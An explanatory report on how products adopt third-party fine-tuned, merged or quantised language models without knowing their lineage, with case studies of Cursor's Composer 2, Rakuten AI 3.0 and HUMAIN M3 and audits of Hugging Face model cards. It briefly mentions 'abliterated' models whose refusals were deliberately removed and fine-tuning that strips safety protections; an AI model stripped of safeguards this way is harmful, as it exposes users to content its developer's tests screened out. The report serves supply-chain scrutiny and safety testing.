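# Third-party fine-tuned models in products: how teams adopt them without knowing their history, and which checks could catch unsafe ones

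## How a third-party fine-tuned model ends up in a product

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Training a capable model from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, but many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and publish the altered version. A third-party fine-tuned model is one that somebody other than the original developer has trained further. The people who build a product or an internal tool on it (the application team) did neither round of training and may know little about the model beyond its name.

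### Weights and four ways to change them

After its first training, a model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers train it again, on examples of instructions with good responses and on judgements of which responses are better, until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The result is an instruct model, the usual starting point for a product. Its refusals depend on the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and geography. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also put filters around it, but people who download the weights don't get those filters.

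Anyone who changes a model's weights makes a derived model, and the model they started from is its parent. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, calls the parent the "base model". This can be confusing because engineers also use that term for a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

Full fine-tuning, one of four common kinds of change, continues a model's training on new data and can change every weight. The new data can specialise the model in, say, legal drafting, or remove its safety protections, as Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (2024).

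Fine-tuning a parent model with an adapter takes fewer resources, because the trainer leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In the best-known kind, LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. An adapter file is useless without its parent, so whoever loads it has to know what the parent is. But anyone can add BA to W, save the sum and publish the result, which looks like any other complete model.

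Merging needs no training data. Someone combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them. The new model therefore has several parents, each of which may itself be a merge.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 levels, software rounds every weight to the nearest level available. People who quantise a model normally want its behaviour to stay the same, but the rounded weights are no longer the ones its developer tested.

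### Hubs, cards and the base-model field

Derived models reach their users mostly through model hubs, sites from which people and programs download models by name. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a repository name, and anyone can open an account. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, has its own hub.

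A model card is the document that should tell a downloader what a model is. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with one, as a record of one or two pages. The suggested headings include the developer, the version, the intended and out-of-scope uses, the training data and the test results for different groups of people. The list is meant for a developer describing its own model, and it has no entry for the parent model that a fine-tuned model was built from.

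Hugging Face added a metadata field, `base_model`, for recording which model another was made from. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the field is in a block of machine-readable metadata at the top of the model card, a text file named README.md. The uploader, or a tool acting for the uploader, enters the parent model's name there, or several names for a merge. The site then links to the parent and determines whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, unless the uploader has already set the relation.

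The uploader reports which parent model was fine-tuned, and doing so is voluntary. *Building a model card*, part of a Hugging Face course for newcomers, says that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". The site also did little to catch mistakes in July 2024, when Stalnaker and colleagues collected the metadata of 760,460 models and found 675 that listed themselves as their own parent, an error that a one-line check would have stopped.

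### From developer to application

Hugging Face's guide to running models with Ollama suggests a few repositories to try. One of them, under the account bartowski, is Humanish-LLama3-8B-Instruct-GGUF. The name describes how the model was made. Somebody took an instruct model with 8 billion weights from Meta's Llama 3 family and trained it further to sound more human, and the result was then compressed and saved in a format called GGUF. Meta's model, the fine-tuned version and the compressed copy are three sets of weights, all made before any application uses the model.

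At the start, Meta is in the best position to describe the model. It knows the training data, the intended uses, the tests it ran and the exact files it tested, and it can publish as much of this as it likes. Big developers do not always do so. Stalnaker and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's image model clip-vit-large-patch14-336, which had 5.8 million downloads and a model card with almost nothing beyond training settings and software versions.

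Whoever did the "humanish" training knows which version of the parent model they started from, what data they used, what they were trying to achieve, and whether they checked afterwards that the model still refused what it used to refuse. Passing on the basics takes little work. Thinking Machines' *publish hub*, the manual page of a commercial fine-tuning service, documents an upload command that writes the parent, the datasets and the licence into a model card if the user supplies them.

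Documentation tends to shrink at this step. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. Roughly 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Licences also change in about 15% of the parent-child pairs they examined, mostly towards looser terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, yet when children of Gemma models carry a different licence, it is most often Apache or MIT, which contain no such terms. Length is a crude measure, because a short card that links to a good parent card may lose little information about the parent. But if the child's card leaves out the new training, the parent's card can't supply that information,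 because it was written before the training happened.

The next step is making a compressed copy of the model. The account that does this has usually taken no part in the training, so it can at most identify the earlier models and their sources accurately. The file format's specification, distributed as Debian's *gguf.md*, defines optional entries for each parent model's name, author, version and address, for the datasets, and for the person who quantised the model. The required general entries cover technical matters such as the model's architecture. Software should treat any value left blank as unknown.

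On the hub, the link back depends on the same voluntary field as before, `base_model`. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantised versions in a separate repository and use this field to connect them to the original. Whether they do so depends largely on individual habit. In June 2024, for example, Hugging Face staff member julien-c asked bartowski to add the field to a repository, in a discussion titled *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*. The reply was "I'll have to include that from now on". Even a correct entry leads back only one step, to the fine-tune. To get from there to Meta, a reader has to open the fine-tune's page and rely on its uploader having filled in the field as well.

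The last step is to run a one-line command, `ollama run` followed by the site's name, the account and the repository, which a team can do without opening the model card. If the command doesn't specify a level of compression, Ollama uses a common 4-bit version or, if there isn't one, "one reasonable quant type" from the repository. The team may also be adopting more than the weights, because the uploader can include separate files with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), the template that formats the conversation, and settings for how the model picks its words.

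Application frameworks can hide even this line. Spring (2024), which makes a widely used framework for Java programs, showed developers how to use bartowski's copy of Google's Gemma 2. The developer puts the model's name in the configuration, and the code that requests a reply calls a generic "chat client". By default, the framework also downloads a second model, mxbai-embed-large, which turns text into numbers for searching, so a product can contain a model that nobody on the team specified.

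Stalnaker and colleagues traced 53,151 chains of models through their declared parents. The most common length was three models, the median was four, and the longest chain had 40. The average was higher, at 6.2, probably partly because merges give a model many ancestors, and the model is counted once for every route that leads to it. In 82.9% of the chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. These figures cover only parents that uploaders declared, so they describe the better-documented part of the hub.

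### What a team can fail to know

A team can be "unaware" of a model's history in four different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The team may not know that the model is derived from another. A new name and an empty `base_model` field don't show whether someone trained the model from scratch or adapted an existing one and left the field blank.

A team may also know that its model has a parent but identify the wrong one. Sometimes the metadata is ambiguous. Stalnaker and colleagues found 16,477 cases in which an uploader gave a parent's name without the account, and several accounts can use the same name. Besides Facebook's well-known roberta-base, there were 39 other models called "roberta-base". A popular name can also be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 is a very large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also released small models under the same name. According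 to Ollama's page for them, the short name `deepseek-r1:8b` loads DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. That model's weights descend from Alibaba's Qwen 3, and it was trained on text from the large R1, a technique called distillation. A team that records "DeepSeek" as the parent has named the source of the training text instead of the source of the weights.

A team can also know the correct parent model and still not know what the further training changed. From the name "Humanish", a team can infer the aim of the training but not the data, the method or the side effects. Another repository that Hugging Face's guide suggests has "abliterated" in its name, which is hobbyists' slang for a model whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed. Only people who know the term will learn this from the name.

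Finally, the file may not be the one the team meant to use, even if no one intended harm. The 8-billion-weight model in DeepSeek's January 2025 release was built on Meta's Llama 3.1. When a replacement built on another company's model, Qwen, came out that May, Ollama put it under the existing `deepseek-r1` label, which the programmer Simon Willison described as adding to the confusion. Someone who typed the same short name in February and again in July would have received a Llama-based model the first time and a Qwen-based one the second. An attacker who replaces a file exploits the same weakness, which is that the owner of a name can change which file it points to.

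In practice, a team can have one of these gaps without the other. It can verify that its file is identical to the one the uploader published and still not know what the uploader did to the model. It can also have the model's full lineage documented while its servers load a different file.

### When a vendor made the choice

Often a supplier, rather than the product team, chooses the model. A company buys a customer-service assistant, a transcription tool or access to a hosted model under the supplier's own brand, and the weights were chosen by that supplier or by one further up the chain. The buyer then has no repository name to look up and no file to inspect. The supplier may have any of the four gaps itself, in which case the buyer inherits them, and the buyer also lacks whatever the supplier knows but doesn't pass on. Public hubs don't record these arrangements, so counts like those above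 can't show how common they are. The buyer can ask the supplier about the model's history, preferably before signing.

### Why the parent's safety evaluation does not carry over

Suppose the team does trace its model back to Meta and finds a thorough safety evaluation there, which measured the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answered. Meta measured this on the original weights, with a particular system prompt, template and other settings. The product runs different weights, probably with different settings, so the team can't infer the product's share from Meta's result alone. It would also need to know that none of the changes in between affected how the model handles such requests, and Meta's evaluation can't show that because it came before the changes.

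A small change to a model's weights can still cause a large change in its behaviour. An adapter can add less than 1% to the number of weights, but fine-tuning adjusts the weights specifically to change the output. Quantisation rounds each weight slightly and is meant to preserve the output, so it is safer to assume that behaviour will change little. In both cases, this remains an assumption until someone tests the model. The derived model could also be safer than its parent, and finding out how often models become more or less safe requires measurement.

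Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, make the same point about what they call artefacts: a developer evaluates one artefact, and no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates its derivatives before people use them. They conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable models. Even if one rejects that policy, their reasoning applies equally to a small model on a laptop. An application team therefore does not need to reconstruct and test every link in the chain, because testing the final file with the settings the product will use measures the behaviour that matters. However, the test covers only the requests it includes, and a team will find it harder to choose those requests if it does not know what the extra training was for.

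## Composer 2, Rakuten AI 3.0 and HUMAIN M3: products whose parent model was not named

In 2026, an American software company, a Japanese retail and finance group and a Saudi state-backed company each launched a large language model as its own, at first telling customers little or nothing about the parent model. Within about a day of each launch, outsiders had linked the model to a Chinese one.

### How a developer found Composer 2's parent

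Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI model writes and changes software on request. It offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also its competitors. On 19 March 2026 it released a model, Composer 2, under its own name. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the release as an attempt to keep pace with those two companies. Cursor had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers at the time, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

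Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), gave the model's price and compared its test scores with those of two earlier Composers, but did not name its parent model. The closest hint was a sentence crediting the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the first stage of training, and continuing it requires an existing model. A specialist might have asked which model that was, but other readers could easily have assumed it was an earlier Composer.

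A developer who goes by the name Fynn identified Composer 2's parent model within a day. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy server, a program that sits between an application and the internet and records what passes. One request contained the identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is the company behind Cursor. Kimi K2.5 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had published its weights in January. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and the trainer strengthens whatever scored well. The digits 0317 look like a date two days before the launch.

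Accounts of the discovery differ a little. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) places the string in a response from Cursor's servers, not in a request to them. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees with the find, but Tech Newsday says they analysed the model publicly after the developer's post had spread. It matters more to a buyer that Cursor closed the gap almost at once, so the method no longer works. Fynn reported that Composer 1.5 had blocked this sort of interception and called the gap in Composer 2 "probably an oversight".

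The identifier alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since it is only a label that somebody typed, but Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours. On 20 March Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it used the model through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog" and promised to do better with the next model.

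A customer deciding on 19 March could have seen a price, a set of scores and the phrase about continued pretraining. The useful question for Cursor would have been which weights the training started from, because an honest answer would have to name Kimi K2.5. Asking "Did you train this model yourselves?" would probably not have helped, because Cursor could truthfully have said yes. The starting weights can change between releases, so the customer would have to ask again each time. Composer 2.5, released in May, also started from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor is now training models from scratch, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

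### What Kimi's licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users, or brings in more than 20 million US dollars a month, the company must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. A commenter quoted this wording in the forum discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, and it matches the licence file Moonshot published with a sibling model, except for the version number. The condition covers "any derivative works", so it still applies if a company trains the model further.

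Cursor was probably far below the limit on users, but its reported revenue was above the limit on revenue, according to Tech Newsday, and its interface showed only the name Composer 2. On the public terms alone, Cursor should have displayed Kimi's name, and Tech Newsday reports that Moonshot at first raised the possibility of a violation. Moonshot then called the partnership authorised. A model's owner can agree different terms with a particular customer, and the terms of this partnership are not public. Moonshot may have waived the display requirement or chosen not to enforce it, so the episode doesn't establish that Cursor broke the licence. VentureBeat says only that Cursor "may not" have met the attribution requirement at first.

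Even if every company complied with a clause like this, buyers would learn little about the market as a whole. A supplier with 5 million dollars in monthly revenue can build on Kimi K2.5 without showing the model's name to anyone.

### What Cursor trained, and what "a quarter of the compute" means

Later in March, Cursor described the training in detail in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team had compared candidate parent models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of a changing state, how much programming knowledge they had, and how efficiently they ran. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

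Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. It did most of this on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then moved to sequences of up to 256,000, and finished with a short round of training on example coding tasks. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which the model worked through programming tasks in a copy of the Cursor environment and all of its weights were updated according to the results. Besides correct code, the team rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model developed unintended habits, such as leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, the team added further rewards to correct them.

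Cursor did a great deal of work on the model and didn't just relabel a download. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training) behind the final model came from the parent. If the figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, which is a different claim, and neither outlet shows the calculation.

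Compute measures effort, so the split doesn't show that a quarter of the behaviour comes from Kimi and three-quarters from Cursor. The effort needed to change a model's behaviour varies enormously with the change, and much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks rather than adjusting weights. In Cursor's case, each adjustment was small enough that the changes to a trillion weights compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", although many such steps can add up to a large change. The training also started from Kimi's weights, so behaviour that the new data and rewards didn't cover, such as how the model discusses history or medicine, may have survived more or less intact or shifted by accident, and the compute figure doesn't show which.

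Test scores are more informative, and the technical report includes some for both the parent and the product.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. The model attempts them in the software Cursor trained it to use. It also improved clearly on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to existing software in several programming languages, the improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on whose figure for the parent model is used, and Cursor describes the two models as similar there. The training evidently changed the model a lot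 in the area it targeted and less elsewhere, even within programming.

None of these tests covers refusals. The main text of the technical report describes other evaluations of how the model handles vague requests and interruptions, follows instructions, avoids unwanted edits and writes code, but none of how it responds to harmful requests. A customer who wanted to know whether Composer 2 still refused the requests that Kimi K2.5 refuses would have had to test it.

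Without the parent's name, readers could also misread Cursor's other statements. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg at the launch that Cursor had trained the model exclusively on code and that "It won't be able to write poems." That could apply at most to Cursor's own stage of training, and the technical report describes even that data as only "code-dominated". The parent is a general-purpose model that Moonshot also trained to handle images and video. A security reviewer who believed the launch statement would have been wrong about what data the model was trained on.

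### Rakuten AI 3.0 and the configuration file

Two days before Composer 2 appeared, the Japanese company Rakuten had a similar problem with a model whose weights anyone could download. It had first announced the model, Rakuten AI 3.0, in December as Japan's largest high-performance model, for use in its shopping, finance and other services. A Japanese government programme, GENIAC, paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2025) said it had developed the model "by leveraging the best models from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data and engineering. In the same announcement, it also referred to "developing models in-house". When Rakuten (2026) released the weights on 17 March, it dropped the word "models" from the first phrase, which became "the best from the open source community".

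Rakuten AI 3.0's `config.json` revealed its parent. This small text file specifies the kind of network that software should build before loading the weights. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, the file listed the model type as `deepseek_v3`, and its dimensions matched DeepSeek V3's: 61 layers, each passing on 7,168 numbers per token. Coinlive reported the discovery on the day of the release. Rakuten had also replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with its own Apache licence, and after the discovery it added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026).

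KOCPC's conclusion that the model is merely a repackaged DeepSeek V3 goes further than the evidence. A configuration file describes a network's design, and companies commonly borrow a design and train different weights in it. For instance, Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, reports for the news agency Xinhua that the American company Thinking Machines largely followed DeepSeek V3's architecture for its model Inkling but did not start from a Chinese model's weights. In Rakuten's case, the identical dimensions, the company's own remark about using open models and the copyright notice together make it very likely that the training started from DeepSeek's weights. They don't show which ones, because DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture entry as V3. Comparing the weights could identify the parent model. The evidence also doesn't show how much Rakuten's Japanese training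 changed the model.

How much a customer could find out depended on when and how it encountered the model. From 17 March, anyone considering the download could open the configuration file in a browser and read the entry in under a minute. The model card (Rakuten, 2026) gave exact figures, 671 billion weights with 37 billion active for each token, but did not name a parent. A company that used a Rakuten service in January had no files to open, only the December announcement, which described the design in some detail: about 700 billion weights, three ordinary dense layers, and for each token eight specialised sub-networks plus one that is always active. An engineer who knew DeepSeek V3 well might have recognised it from this description, but few purchasing departments have such an engineer.

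The announcement also included a table where Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 8.88 on a Japanese conversation test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 8.67 and several Japanese models. The table did not include DeepSeek V3. A buyer could have asked Rakuten which released model it had started from and what that model scored on the same test. Comparing the two scores would have shown how much the extra training improved results on that test over a parent model the buyer could download for free.

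### HUMAIN M3 and the "100% Saudi" model

HUMAIN is an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. According to Huxiu, it introduced HUMAIN M3 on 2 September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that the name resembled MiniMax M3, a model the Chinese company MiniMax had released in June, and that both models have 428 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, then clarified that HUMAIN had developed its model from MiniMax's.

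The sourcing here is thinner than for Composer 2 because, among the outlets covering the launch, only Huxiu, a Chinese business site, describes the original claim and its correction. The parent model also went unnamed only briefly. HUMAIN made its formal announcement on 3 September, and the next day Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, and Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) both reported that the model came from the "MiniMax-M3 lineage". A customer who read only the first post would have been misled, but could have learned the model's origin from these reports. Liu adds that the further training used more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text.

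Matching weight counts are weaker evidence than Rakuten's configuration file because they don't describe the design in any detail, but there was little other evidence. HUMAIN offered the model as a preview on its own platform and had only announced plans to release the weights, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026). A customer might also have had reason to believe the claim because HUMAIN had released a smaller Arabic model, ALLaM 34B, a year earlier, which Huxiu says it trained from scratch in Saudi Arabia.

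Once HUMAIN had acknowledged MiniMax M3 as the parent, it could report what the Arabic training had achieved. HUMAIN M3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, which Wallstreetcn reports as 9.03 percentage points above MiniMax M3. These are HUMAIN's own results, but they compare the model with its parent, which Rakuten's table did not do.

Even after the correction, it was unclear who had done the further training. According to most reports, HUMAIN did it itself, but according to Sina's *MiniMax M3模型打造！沙特人工智能公司推出中企开发的阿拉伯语大模型* (2026), which cites Xinhua, HUMAIN commissioned a Chinese company to develop the model. This could matter as much as the parent model to a ministry that wants a model under national control, particularly while Saudi Arabia is pursuing AI partnerships with both China and the United States, as Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026)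 notes. Such a buyer should ask HUMAIN whose weights the training started from, whose staff carried it out, and whose computers they used.

### Is it a new product?

Suppliers can reasonably argue that enough further training makes a new product. Given the gain on CursorBench, a team disappointed by Kimi K2.5 would have been wrong to dismiss Composer 2 because of its parent. Some of what Cursor added is also inventive. It trained the model to summarise its own work when it runs short of space during a long task. VentureBeat reports that, by Cursor's figures, this halved the errors of the usual method while using a fifth of the tokens. VentureBeat also points out that the whole industry builds on other people's work. The Decoder sees nothing wrong with fine-tuning an open model and says it is often the smarter path.

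This is a good argument for judging Composer 2 by its own tests, but a much less convincing reason for leaving out the parent. Further training doesn't change the licence on the original weights or the country they came from, and some customers have rules about both. The Decoder objects only to selling another company's base model under one's own brand without saying so. It guesses that Cursor kept quiet because it didn't want to admit it couldn't build such a model alone, and VentureBeat guesses that the political sensitivity of a Chinese parent was also a reason.

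Because the parent models weren't named, customers couldn't look up what others had already learned about them and use it to decide what to test. An undisclosed parent is not evidence that a model is unsafe, however. Nobody in the coverage of these three launches pointed to harmful behaviour that came from Kimi, DeepSeek or MiniMax, and the further training could have made the models either safer or less safe.

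Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to lawyers, did name its parent model. When it launched Tenet in August 2026, it said the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and compared the two. Wu reports that Harvey trained Tenet in about 1,750 simulated legal work environments over roughly two months. Tenet then fully completed nearly twice as many general legal tasks as the original K3, and about 20% more tasks in drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. The number of general tasks completed may still be small, since most general models fully completed fewer than 10% of such tasks in tests Harvey published in May. But the comparison shows law firms what they would be paying for beyond K3, which is free to download.

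It can also look up K3's licence, which is stricter than Kimi K2.5's. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a company running a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Whether selling Tenet to law firms counts depends on how the licence defines that term, so a cautious client could ask Harvey to show that it has an agreement or doesn't need one.

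## What model cards leave out: two audits of Hugging Face

Law firms could look up Kimi K3 because Harvey named it. Hugging Face gives every uploader a place to name the model they started from, and two studies have examined how uploaders use it. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted the declared parent models across the whole site and checked 378 popular language models by hand. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety information. Popular models nearly always have a card, but it often lacks what an application team most needs to know.

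### The size and shape of the collection

On 25 June 2025, Chen and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face. Uploaders had declared a parent model for 540,838 of them, or about 30%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same share, 29.6%, among the 1.92 million models on the site that August. By 28 February 2026, the site had grown to 2,669,509 public models (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*).

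Fine-tuning, including the training of adapters, produced 79% of the declared derived models, quantisation produced 18.6%, and merging produced 2.4%. Models with a declared parent or child made up 31% of the models on the site but received 88% of the downloads. Models that others had built on received 82% of the site's downloads, and derived models received 15%. Many models belong to both groups.

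The families vary widely in size. Chen and colleagues found 25,184 families, each starting from a model with no declared parent, and 80% had five members or fewer. The ten largest held 173,593 models, almost a third of all models with a declared relative. Much of the collection outside the big families gets little attention. Wu and colleagues excluded recent uploads and small repositories, and only 7% of the remaining 967,002 models had at least two "likes" from users.

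Few people download models that have gone through many rounds of modification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, and trained annotators traced the origins of 2,875 heavily used models. Only about 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. A typical team therefore has a step or two to trace, and its main difficulty is missing records rather than the number of steps.

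Links that uploaders did record can also break. Over 17 weeks in 2025, Chen and colleagues saw an average of 127 parent models disappear from the site each week, leaving about 528 derived models a week without a traceable origin. The `base_model` entry may still be correct, but the page with the parent's documentation is gone. A team that depends on that documentation should save a copy when it adopts the model.

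### What popular cards omit

Chen and colleagues checked by hand a random sample of 378 models from the most-downloaded 10% of text-generation models, a sample large enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. They looked for a licence, performance results, a prompt template, the training dataset and the parent model.

The licence was missing from 28.3% of the models and performance results from 82.8%. Of the 311 models that use a prompt template, 105 didn't provide one. If a team guesses the missing conversation format wrongly, it will run its own safety tests on a badly configured model.

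Chen and colleagues also report that 285 of the 371 models that needed a dataset entry (76.8%) had none. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they exempted only seven of the 378 models, although they accept that merges and quantised copies often involve no new data. Since 177 models declared a parent and only 41 were marked as fine-tunes, the 371 must include many merges and quantised copies. The result for the 41 fine-tunes is easier to interpret. The cards for 30 of them, nearly three-quarters, showed that someone had trained the model further but did not name a dataset.

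At least one of the five items was missing or wrong for 363 of the 378 models (96%). That figure overstates the problem, because missing performance results alone account for most of it, and a card that lacks only test scores counts the same as one that lacks everything. The 45.5% of models that had problems with three or more items are more worrying.

These were popular models, and others are less well documented. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of the 1.86 million models they studied had a card, and that half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. Nearly every model with a declared relative had a card, even if it was only a few characters long. The models without cards were mostly those with no declared relatives, a group that can include derived models whose uploaders left the parent field blank.

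### How to read an empty parent field

To find out how reliable the parent field is, two members of Chen's team checked each of the 378 models against developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge. A third member settled disagreements.

| Parent field | Models | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in | 177 | 172 correct, 5 wrong |
| Empty | 201 | 79 derived from another model, 122 with no parent found |

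Of the 177 entries that uploaders did make, 172 were correct, a precision of 97.2%. But the sample contained at least 251 derived models, 172 with a correct link and 79 with none, so a reader could trace only 172 of the 251, a recall of 68.5%.

The 97.2% precision covers only filled-in fields, so it doesn't show how often a model with an empty field is original. Someone who has followed dozens of parent links and found them all correct will reasonably come to trust the field, and may then take an empty one to mean that the model is original. Recall doesn't directly measure how often that conclusion is wrong, because it is a share of derived models, and the reader doesn't know whether this model is derived. In the sample, 79 of the 201 empty fields belonged to derived models, so a reader who took every empty field to mean "original" would have been wrong 39% of the time. Allowing for the size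 of the sample, the true share among popular text-generation models is probably between 32% and 46%.

The share may well differ for image models or obscure uploads. It is also more likely to be too low than too high, because the reviewers could find a parent only if someone had documented it or they recognised it themselves. If Cursor had published Composer 2's weights with an empty parent field, reviewers working before the leak would probably have put it among the 122.

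An uploader can leave the `base_model` field empty without meaning to hide anything. One of the models without a link was Google's own gemma-2b-it, the version of gemma-2b trained to follow instructions. Anyone who knows that "it" stands for "instruction-tuned" can work out the parent from the name, but a company that checks lineage automatically through the `base_model` field would treat this model as having no parent.

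### Less is known about the training data

Even a correct link to a parent model doesn't show how the model was trained further, and that information is recorded much less often. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face named any training dataset in their metadata, compared with 29.6% that named a parent.

Training data is better documented for the models people download most, but this documentation has been getting worse. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with named and publicly available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. The share going to models with no information about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. The annotators also searched papers and code repositories, so these figures don't depend on the card alone.

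For derived models, the annotators considered only the data used in the latest round of training. This suits an application team, which can look up the parent's data on the parent's page, but it may exaggerate the decline in disclosure. The annotators had to label a derived model "not disclosed" if it mentioned no additional data, and quantised copies usually don't use any. Quantised models grew from almost nothing to 12.2% of downloads over the same years. Even if all of them received that label, they would explain little more than a third of its increase, so most of the decline in disclosure appears to be real.

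### What a count of safety words can show

Chae and colleagues collected the 500 most-downloaded models and their cards on 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 425 (85%) had an explicit licence. The researchers report "safety-specific fields" for 376 models (75.2%).

The audit of safety content listed keywords for each of twelve risk categories from the US standards agency NIST, then counted the models whose cards contained at least one. These keywords can match cards that don't discuss the risk. The audit counted a surprisingly high 256 models as addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the list for that category includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities counts. Similarly, "availability" counts as information security and "ecosystem" as environmental impact.

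A better list would remove these false matches, but a keyword count would still treat "we tested for bias and found the following" the same as "we have not tested for bias". It would also miss a thorough safety report that the card only links to. If someone uploads a derived model and copies the parent's safety section, the copy will score as well as the original even if nobody has tested the new weights. The 75.2% is best read as a generous estimate of how many cards mention safety at all. Chae and colleagues also complain that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and leave out what was tested and when the protections fail.

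They also compared the number of keywords with the number of downloads and found almost no relationship, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. The false matches make the individual scores unreliable, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that a heavily used model is well documented.

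Among 66,909 models, Wu and colleagues found that the most popular tenth had longer cards than the bottom 80%, with more code examples and more links to papers. This is compatible with Chae and colleagues' result because Wu and colleagues compared popular models with ordinary ones and measured the amount of documentation of any kind, while Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500 and only for words about risk. A team can expect a popular model to have better instructions for use, but shouldn't infer anything about its safety from its download count.

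### Restrictions that disappear down the chain

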